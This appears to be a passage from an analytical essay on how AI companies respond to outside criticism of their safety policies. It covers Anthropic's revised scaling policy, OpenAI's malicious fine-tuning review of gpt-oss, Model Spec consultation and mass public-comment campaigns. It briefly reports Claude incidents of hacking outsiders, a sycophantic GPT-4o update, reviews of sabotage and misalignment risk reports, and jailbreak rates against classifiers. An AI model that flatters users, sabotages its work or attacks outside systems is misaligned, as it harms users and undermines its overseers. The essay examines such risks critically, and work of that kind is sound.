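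A commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his wife, the company's president. Anthropic profits from staying competitive, so people have good reason to want evidence beyond the company's own assurance that staying competitive is also best for safety, even though a financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong.

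GovAI worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks, as Anthropic had, but without adding anything like its Risk Reports. Karnofsky thought it better to admit early that companies wouldn't keep such promises than to abandon them at the last moment. He hoped observers would compare what companies publish and put pressure on those that do worse. That could work for companies that publish comparable reports, but GovAI said no other leading developer was yet explaining its decisions in this structured way.

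Several critics thought Anthropic's reasoning led to a different conclusion. GovAI argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should push harder for it. One commenter wished Karnofsky had given more prominence to the admission, deep inside a long essay, that "we can't leave this up to the companies." A defender replied that Anthropic was already helping by publishing its risks and recommending rules for the industry. Anthropic had also promised to propose regulation that would become stricter as the danger grew. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down came closer to what these critics wanted, but nothing shows that they influenced him.

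### Why GovAI came round

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and as GovAI put it, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

Anthropic compared three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception in the footnote, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. It preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

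The comparison is helpful but probably makes the choice look narrower than it was. Karnofsky discusses another option: preparing the new policy but waiting to introduce it until Anthropic needed the exception. He didn't think this would obviously have been wrong, but he rejected it because staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans and because he doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone. Anthropic could also have dropped the commitment and added the stronger promises that GovAI itself recommended.

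GovAI was also pleased that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, had promised to try to match better safeguards at other companies, and would report on models it used only internally. Such models can be dangerous before the public sees them. The researchers still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They said that whether the rewrite was a net benefit would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

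### What changed in versions 3.1 and 3.2

Anthropic revised the policy twice in the next ten weeks. It credited objectors with only some of the changes.

| Version | Change | Earlier objection | Credit from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | The wording had two possible meanings | Yes, to unnamed "readers" |
| 3.1 | A statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't list | Unclear whether it would | Yes, to unnamed "readers" |
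| 3.1 | New wording on internal feedback about Risk Reports | None apparent | None |
| 3.1 | A different test for which internal models a Risk Report must cover | None apparent | None |
| 3.2 | More power for the Trust over external review | GovAI complained of too much self-reporting | None |

Anthropic adopted the stricter reading of its threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which fully answered the complaint about ambiguity. It also added a second route, under which models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

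The statement about pausing achieved less. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even where none of its promises about competitors applied. It described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. This answered anyone who thought the new policy ruled out other pauses. It didn't answer the main objection, that Anthropic no longer had to pause, because Anthropic promised only to consider it.

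The other two changes in version 3.1 were easier to miss. Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. In version 3.1, Anthropic promised to seek internal feedback and said it could use that feedback to improve the report, but it no longer required the reviewers to be separate. It listed this change in the policy's changelog. On its web page, it mentioned only the two clarifications that readers had prompted and some "smaller edits for style and clarity".

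The changelog doesn't specifically mention the new test for internal models. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover an internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Under version 3.1, it has to cover one that poses significant risks beyond those of models in an earlier report. Suppose Anthropic reports on a dangerous internal model in March and then builds another that is equally dangerous. If neither is public, the first rule would require the next report to cover the new model, but the second might not. (Both versions always include models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.)

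Anthropic may have had a sensible reason for this change, such as avoiding repetition. But GovAI approved of the rewrite partly because it covered internal models, so Anthropic should have explained the change. Anthropic did publish a redline, a copy that marks every edit, so a careful reader could find it.

Version 3.2 partly addressed GovAI's complaint about self-reporting. Anthropic had previously promised only to consult the Trust when choosing external reviewers. It now let the Trust request a review of a Risk Report and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. The change came after GovAI's analysis, but GovAI may not have caused it. Karnofsky had already written in February that Anthropic ought to require external review somewhat earlier and might revise the rule, so the company could have been following its own plans.

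### Calvin's complaint and Amodei's delay

The central objection persisted into October 2026, when Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitments to slow down or stop in his list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied to him that month. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, which it had revised again in July. The version 3.0 threshold was based on the higher of the two AI research thresholds in the old policy. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, crossing that higher threshold would have required Anthropic either to protect its weights from state-backed thieves or to pause. He had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty had less serious consequences for it, and the declaration fits his prediction. It also fits Calvin's complaint, because Anthropic had reached a point at which it once seemed to promise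 to stop, and its policy no longer required it to stop.

Anthropic postponed training its next model until it met higher safety standards, which is evidence against the fear that the company would never wait for safety once it had dropped its promise. The postponement also suggests that Karnofsky may have been too pessimistic about unilateral delays, though he was talking about significant ones and this one lasted about two months. Calvin could still reply that Anthropic itself chose the standard and the length of the delay, and could have chosen not to wait at all.

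## What does a point-by-point reply to objections look like?

Amodei came close to a point-by-point reply in October 2026, when he answered nine complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz reproduces the answer with a summary. Amodei regarded four of the complaints, such as the one about the company's huge deals for computing power, as concerning ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three others better, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. He defended the remaining two, the rewritten policy and the separate compliance framework, because he thought the company needed the flexibility.

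Calvin could tell from this which points Amodei accepted. Amodei also listed safety measures Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage, such as keeping its Mythos models from general release between February and June. That list is relevant to Calvin's broader question of whether Anthropic is a responsible company, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the company should have kept its promise to pause.

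Nobody had asked Calvin for his views, and most of what he complained about had already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes invited criticism, and outsiders can check at least part of what they did with it.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI couldn't rely on filters or account bans to stop misuse, so before the release it tried what an attacker might do, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. It trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested whether the result reached the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

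OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method. This kind of training takes a lot of resources, so OpenAI wanted the three to review its experiments rather than repeat them. It gave them a draft of its research paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers for an hour.

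According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety report published with the models, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. In an appendix, OpenAI lists the changes it made and explains why it rejected the other three urgent ones.

Some of the advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model that did well on it might therefore reach High. METR wanted OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA, since an attacker who cared about laboratory work would presumably do the same. OpenAI accepted this advice, had o3 insert errors into biology procedures, and added the results to the training data.

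One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, answering that the test still gave a valuable signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. It added that broadening the criteria so close to the release wasn't practical, though it did create another troubleshooting test with questions that models could not have seen in training.

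This is a good reply, because a biologist who disagrees knows what to argue about. The point about timing is its weakest part, because OpenAI chose the release date and could not recall the models if the criteria turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI also declined to use better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) throughout its tests. It had already given the model several attempts at each task, and expected further improvements to cost a lot and reveal little. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, but they can see that OpenAI refused because of the cost and didn't dispute that better scaffolding might help.

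### METR's account of the same review

METR (2025) published its own account that October. It had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of them, but METR counted 8. The difference probably comes from a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR considered only partly met.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
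| Ways to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Extra tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 |

The two organisations' figures are slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But OpenAI counted 12 urgent recommendations and METR marked six of its own as urgent, so the other reviewers would have made six urgent ones. Perhaps OpenAI split or reclassified some recommendations. It could have prevented the confusion by numbering all 22 and saying who made each one.

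Only one of METR's six urgent recommendations, the request for clear criteria, was about how OpenAI applies its framework rather than how it ran the experiment. METR wanted to know, for example, which expert scores a model would have to beat before OpenAI called it High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats, available safeguards and other factors.

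METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them before running the tests. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Both answers could be true if the thresholds feed into a wider judgement. But registering a threshold in advance is meant to show that nobody moved it after seeing the results, and OpenAI gave outsiders no way to check that.

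A developer might reasonably worry about being held to a score on a test that later turns out to be faulty. METR allowed for this by suggesting that OpenAI could keep updating its thresholds as long as it showed them to the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that used them.

The adoption rate also needs context because OpenAI had decided in advance what kinds of recommendations it would accept. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve either the tests or the methods for bringing out dangerous abilities, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and the review gave no one a way to argue that OpenAI shouldn't release such models at all. OpenAI could have adopted all 22 recommendations without considering that objection.

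METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked for one substantial cut. METR had compared the final paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison. Readers lost some of the evidence on the recommendation where METR and OpenAI disagreed most.

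### Asking the public about the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, for instance when someone asks for medical advice or help with a political speech. It isn't a safety framework and has no capability thresholds or rules about pausing. But OpenAI revises it often and describes it as a public reference point that people can criticise and help to improve.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported the results of a survey of over 1,000 people. The participants were originally from more than 50 countries and varied in age, gender, education and experience with AI, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). But the sample wasn't representative of the world. It leaned towards people living in the US and Mexico, and almost all the questions were in English.

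OpenAI showed these people requests that a user might make, each with several possible answers, and asked them to rank the answers and explain their choices. It didn't ask them to read the document and comment on it. It then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. If the request was for a speech against immigration, for example, OpenAI would find a disagreement when a participant preferred a refusal but the model judged that the Model Spec favoured writing the speech.

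The advantage over a comment form is that most people will never read a long policy document, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. The drawback is that OpenAI depended on a model to interpret its rules. If the model misinterpreted a rule, participants could seem to disagree with the Model Spec when they didn't, or the rule could seem popular when it wasn't.

OpenAI reported agreement of about 80%. It turned the remaining disagreements into proposed changes to the text, then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility, according to the Longterm Wiki. It also released the survey data, so other researchers can look for disagreements that OpenAI missed.

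Among other changes, OpenAI updated its guidance on political content. A number of participants had wanted it to let its models write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individualized persuasion on a very large scale. The refusal is an example of OpenAI handling persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, as it had said in April it would.

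Participants also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed to do more research and product work first. Including this in the announcement could invite people to keep asking about it, but it showed participants that OpenAI had accepted their argument and not yet acted on it.

However, participants could not trace what happened to any particular comment. OpenAI decided which disagreements were important enough to become proposals and how to word them, so it was in effect replying to objections it had written itself, using other people's preferences as evidence. That may be unavoidable with a thousand participants, and the published data makes the process easier to check, but it gives a company much more control over the argument than it has when METR sends it a numbered list.

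### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has mostly invited criticism of its risk assessments. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on whether its models might act against people's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, and called the report practice for possible future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

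Mowshowitz noted that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive, public outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic also said the policy would require such reviews in certain circumstances, which its models had not yet reached. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. When Mowshowitz discussed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not yet used its new power to request a review, and he thought it should do so next time.

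The policy doesn't appear to oblige Anthropic to answer reviewers, but the company has sometimes done so by changing the report. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, then a revised version that Anthropic gave it on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews, explained the differences between them, and said it would publish another if the public report changed in a way that affected its opinion. The later review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

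This approach improves on OpenAI's appendix by letting the critic say whether the revision worked. OpenAI appears, from the totals, to have counted the request for clear criteria among its successes. Readers learned that METR disagreed only when METR published its own account more than two months later.

METR was harsher about the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an original and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even in the update, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

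METR criticized the argument in Anthropic's report, though a poor argument can still reach the right conclusion. The Supreme Court similarly criticized the reasoning behind EPA's ozone plan, but the Court could suspend the plan. METR could only publish its assessment, which it did more than two months after Anthropic published the report.

METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the section on misalignment (models pursuing goals that people didn't intend) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz wrote in a heading about the review that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

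Anthropic had the right to veto that review. It made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback led only to minor changes and didn't alter any conclusion. That is reassuring about this review, but the veto limits what readers can infer from the published reviews as a group, because any review Anthropic blocked would be missing. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future reviews to have different terms, following a new Anthropic policy on independent evaluators.

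METR already had better terms for its work, published on 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic also gave METR far more to look at. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes eleven weeks of access to internal test scores, information about how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate was redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than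 METR would like.

McCandlish replied the same day. As ETV Bharat quotes him, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he rejected the complaint about redactions, giving reasons for them. He didn't address METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold. He deferred that question, promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

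### Whether outside review is now compulsory

Five days later, Anthropic gave part of its answer about the threshold in its share prospectus. On the eve of the company's stock market debut, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's summary of the story links this to the change in the prospectus from "may imminently meet" to "has met", so the report seems to describe the declaration of 10 November rather than a further step.

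The declaration might have made outside review mandatory. Zinner writes that Anthropic's plans for this threshold include Risk Reports on its progress and findings, "subject to external review". It would also make sense for Anthropic to require review when its models start to speed up research dramatically, since outsiders would then have the most trouble keeping up.

However, the declaration was about future models. Zinner notes that in the safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. If the duty depends on which models a Risk Report covers, it might not apply until those future models exist. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. Neither that statement nor the coverage of the Financial Times story shows that review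 is now mandatory.

Anthropic has since taken other precautions. On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause gives reviewers more time but no right to see anything or get a reply.

### How much the critics could see and say

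| | gpt-oss recommendations | Model Spec survey | Reviews of Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the critics? | OpenAI | OpenAI, which recruited a broad sample | Anthropic; the Trust must now approve reviewers the policy requires |
| What could they see? | A draft paper, training details and trial results | Sample requests and answers | Internal reports; for the November work, also test scores and staff interviews |
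| Could the company limit what they published? | Yes, through a nondisclosure agreement | OpenAI reported the results itself and released the data | Yes, by veto in October and by redaction in November |
| Did it publish rejected points with reasons? | Yes, for three urgent recommendations | Yes, for some proposals | Not item by item; McCandlish explained the redactions |

The companies chose their reviewers in every case, but the reviewers still criticized them. METR told Anthropic that an argument was inadequate, and Anthropic invited it back. METR also pressed OpenAI twice on the same point and then reported that the answer was incomplete. The companies' influence is clearer in the questions they asked. OpenAI asked how to improve an experiment, and Anthropic asked whether its risk assessments were sound. Neither asked these reviewers whether the rules in its safety framework were strict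 enough, so a critic with that objection would have had to raise it uninvited, as Calvin did.

The people with the most access to a company's internal work had the least freedom to publish what they saw. Anyone can download the Model Spec data and dispute OpenAI's reading of it, but the participants knew nothing about OpenAI's internal work. METR saw Anthropic's unreleased results but could not show readers most of the evidence that persuaded it. A company can reduce this problem without publishing its secrets by letting the reviewer say, in its own words, which objections remain unanswered. METR did this for both companies, and its accounts are more informative than either company's count of the changes it made.

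## Which objections deserve the most weight?

OpenAI's outside reviewers made only 22 recommendations about gpt-oss, so the company could deal with each one separately. A developer that asks for public comments on a draft framework may get thousands, many of them copies and some submitted under the names of people who didn't write them. Its experts can't study them all with equal care, so it has to decide which ones matter most.

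### Judging an objection by its content

An objection is no more likely to be right because many people submit copies of it. A developer will learn more by asking whether the objection bears on the decision, what evidence supports it, whether it would change the outcome if true, and who would suffer if the company ignored it. US courts consider roughly the first three of these questions, but not the fourth, when they decide which comments an agency must answer.

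Suppose a developer plans to relax a filter on virology questions because it blocks too many students, and two thousand students write in to agree. One virologist objects that the filter has been stopping people from learning how to make a dangerous virus, and attaches a dozen prompts as evidence. Staff can check her claim in a day, and if she is right, the plan has to change. The students' letters are relevant too, but the developer already knew that the filter annoyed students, and the last thousand letters add very little to the first thousand.

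The potential harm matters most when the evidence is weak. A vague warning about a flaw that could kill thousands of people may deserve a week of an engineer's time even if it is probably wrong. But it doesn't justify changing the policy until somebody has checked it, because otherwise anyone could get a policy changed by predicting a catastrophe.

Complaints also come disproportionately from people whom safeguards inconvenience. A user whose harmless question gets blocked notices immediately and can post about it or cancel a subscription. The potential victims of a biological attack don't know that a filter is protecting them, and most of them aren't customers. Few users comment on the text of a safety framework, but many complain when a safeguard interrupts them, so a company that counts complaints will be under pressure to loosen its safeguards.

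OpenAI gave popularity too much weight in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

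### When numbers matter

In statements attached to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), law professors Richard Pierce and Nina Mendelson disagreed about how much the number of comments should matter. The Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took no position.

Pierce argued that agencies should ignore the number of comments for or against a rule when deciding on it. In his view, notice and comment is meant to gather evidence, and comments that merely state support or opposition have no value. He added that every scholar who had studied the question had concluded that comment counts can't reliably measure public opinion.

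Mendelson replied that the law invites people to submit "views" as well as data, and that agencies often have to make value judgements. One of her examples is how much nearby accessible bathrooms matter to the dignity of wheelchair users. Another is the Coast Guard's plan in the early 2000s to practise firing live weapons on the Great Lakes. The Coast Guard thought the plan was justified and carried little risk, but eventually abandoned it. Mendelson thinks the Coast Guard would have learned how strongly the public opposed the plan if it had seriously asked for comments.

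She agrees with Pierce that rulemaking isn't a popular vote. But she thinks that when an agency receives a very large number of comments, it should try to find out why people feel so strongly and at least answer the comments briefly.

Mendelson's argument fits some disputes over safety frameworks better than others. A filter doesn't work just because ten thousand people say it does, but no expert can settle how much risk a company may impose on everyone else to keep up with its rivals. If ten thousand people tell a company that it has accepted too much risk, the company has learned something relevant, though not how common that view is. It could find out by surveying a random sample of the public, including people who don't use its products.

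### Fake comments and inflated counts

The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million of the comments came from a secret campaign by large broadband companies. One college student submitted another 7.7 million in support of net neutrality. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the New York attorney general found no direct evidence that the companies knew their contractors were committing fraud, and that three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

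Pierce points out that each side had roughly the same number of fake comments. Few comments of any kind seem to have received an individual reply. The FCC, unusually, cited specific comments in its responses, but *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that found only about 1,200 matches between comments and responses.

A government website's own count can also be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test that raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. Even 164,000 was exceptional,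 since comments on a proposal rarely reach six figures, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026).

### Campaigns that use AI

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, although its proposals usually attract a handful of comments at most. The board rejected the fees 7 to 5.

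The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that offers AI tools for writing personalised letters. Matt Klink, a consultant who took credit for the campaign, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the fees.

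District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's story. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece, treats all the messages as fake. Three denials are alarming, but they can't show how many of the 20,000 messages were fake. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI.

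Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the plan.

The opinion piece describes a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents denied sending emails that an industry group had submitted in their names through another platform, Speak4. *Dems Seek Probe Of Suspect Comments On DOL Proposal* (Hoff, 2026) reports that three Democratic lawmakers asked in September 2026 for an investigation into reports of fake comments on a Labor Department proposal about retirement plans.

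Agencies have traditionally used software to group identical letters from mass campaigns. AI makes this harder because it can give every sender a differently worded letter. A developer would do better to group comments by argument. Twenty thousand versions of "this will raise my bills" are a single objection about cost, and the developer should answer it if it is a good one, even if a lobbyist wrote every copy. The sender's identity matters when it is part of the evidence. If a hospital laboratory complains that a filter blocks its diagnostic work, the developer needs to know that the laboratory exists.

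The Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies on these problems in 2021. It said agencies may post one example of a mass comment but should include all the copies in the reported total. Where feasible, they should flag comments they have identified as computer-generated. They should let people have a comment removed or made anonymous if someone else submitted it in their name, even after the deadline. If an agency relies on a comment it knows is computer-generated or falsely attributed, it should disclose this in the final rule.

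An AI company could adopt all of this without much trouble. The Conference also recommended that agencies put specific questions in their proposals, and doing the same would probably help a developer even more. Asking "Which harmless laboratory tasks does this filter block?" should produce better evidence than a general request for feedback.

### Who persuades agencies?

In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on a water pollution rule, and that 87.1% supported it. About 90% of the comments came from mass campaigns, mostly run by environmental groups. The final rule gave the campaigns broadly what they wanted, which was not typical for mass campaigns.

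In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues compared 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules with 417 comments from companies and other organisations. Where EPA's replies identified individual comments, the agency mentioned 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments at least once. But it mentioned the average campaign 3 times and the average organisation's comment 14 times.

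The researchers also checked whether each rule had changed in the ways commenters requested, for instance by becoming stricter or taking effect later. On average, the changes matched 42% of the organisations' requests and 26% of the campaigns'.

EPA may have weighed comments by their content, since campaign letters averaged only 227 words and usually had little evidence in them. But regulated companies and their associations wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, while 68% of the campaigns came from groups that generally wanted stricter rules. Balla and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of a detailed argument from the effect of being a business, and the gap in how often requests matched changes was not statistically significant in every version of their analysis.

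Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested directly for a bias toward business in 2006. They compared what commenters wanted with how the rules changed, using almost 1,700 comments on over 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. These were fairly ordinary rules that drew, on average, at most about 55 comments each, so the result may not apply to a dispute that attracts millions.

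*When Will They Listen?*, a later study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. According to the Niskanen Center, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies were especially responsive to coalitions of different kinds of organisations.

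*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) studied individual requirements in EPA rules. EPA revised 69% of the requirements that five or more people had commented on, and 51.5% of the rest. However, when requirements within the same rulemaking were compared, the difference was too uncertain to rely on. EPA also revised requirements about as often when someone supported them (68.3%) as when someone opposed them (62.3%).

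This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because a revision could have favoured either side. But Fan and Yao argue that much of the inequality arises before an agency responds, because only some people can find the important requirement in a 200-page proposal and challenge it. They guessed from the titles of submissions whether a comment came from an organisation, so their results on that point are less certain.

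Different commenters also raise different kinds of argument. In the data that Spangher and colleagues collected, industry focused mainly on costs and law firms on legal problems, while individuals raised much more varied concerns. A developer that rewards technical evidence will tend to favour people who can pay for it. It can partly correct for this by helping commenters develop promising objections. For example, if a nurse reports that a model gave a patient dangerous advice but can't say which safeguard failed, the developer's engineers can use its logs to find out.

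Some influence never appears in the comments. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, describes a study which found that more lobbying at the White House office that reviews federal rules led to more extensive changes, and that the process tended to favour businesses. A developer should therefore record objections from large customers and investors in the same way as those from the public.

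### When users say a safeguard is too strict

OpenAI's users have complained most loudly about ChatGPT, not its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around the old model, and others had become emotionally attached to it. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

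OpenAI had not presented the withdrawal as a safety measure, so reversing it didn't break a safety promise. The protests were good evidence that an abrupt change hurts people, but not that GPT-4o was safe for the users most attached to it, since a model that flatters people could make them more attached. Advance notice would have made the change less abrupt without settling whether the model was safe. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and went ahead despite new protests.

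The next dispute was about a safeguard. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In early September, the company announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. Later that month, paying users noticed that other models were answering some of the messages they had sent to GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the safeguard, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

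Users had at least two different complaints. One was that OpenAI was switching models without telling them at the time. OpenAI could fix this by labelling each switch, with little or no loss of safety. Another was that adults should be free to choose a model even for emotional conversations. If OpenAI agreed to this, the harm would fall mostly on a small number of vulnerable people, who might not be able to join the argument.

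In October, Altman said OpenAI's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company could now safely relax most of its restrictions because it had reduced the serious risks. About two weeks later, OpenAI published its own tests, in which an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. Those results are a relevant reason to loosen a safeguard, but OpenAI should have published them before announcing the decision so critics could examine them.

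When a developer changes a safeguard in response to objections, it is correcting a mistake if it has learned something about the safeguard, such as that the safeguard blocks harmless requests or that another method would protect people just as well. If it has learned only that customers are angry, it is probably giving up safety for popularity. The developer can check by asking whether it would have made the same change if only ten people had presented the same evidence.

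Yielding to a popular demand is sometimes justified, though. A safeguard that drives most users to a less careful competitor may protect nobody. But a company that makes this argument should show that users are leaving and that the products they switch to are more dangerous.

### Researchers and vetted access

Biologists and security researchers have a stronger version of the same complaint, because the filters can block work that protects people. A vaccine researcher may ask about the same virus as someone planning an attack, and a security engineer has to find a flaw before she can fix it.

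In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a prototype of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%. The prototype raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but that average can hide a serious problem for biologists, whose harmless questions look most like dangerous ones. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had reduced false alarms tenfold since first describing the system. Reducing false alarms is the right kind of response to the complaint, provided that the classifiers still catch as many dangerous requests, which a count of false alarms doesn't measure.

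Developers have also responded with vetted access, relaxing some safeguards for people whose identity they have checked. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, so that people doing defensive work could verify their identity and face fewer interruptions. Anthropic can exempt some vetted customers from its biology filters.

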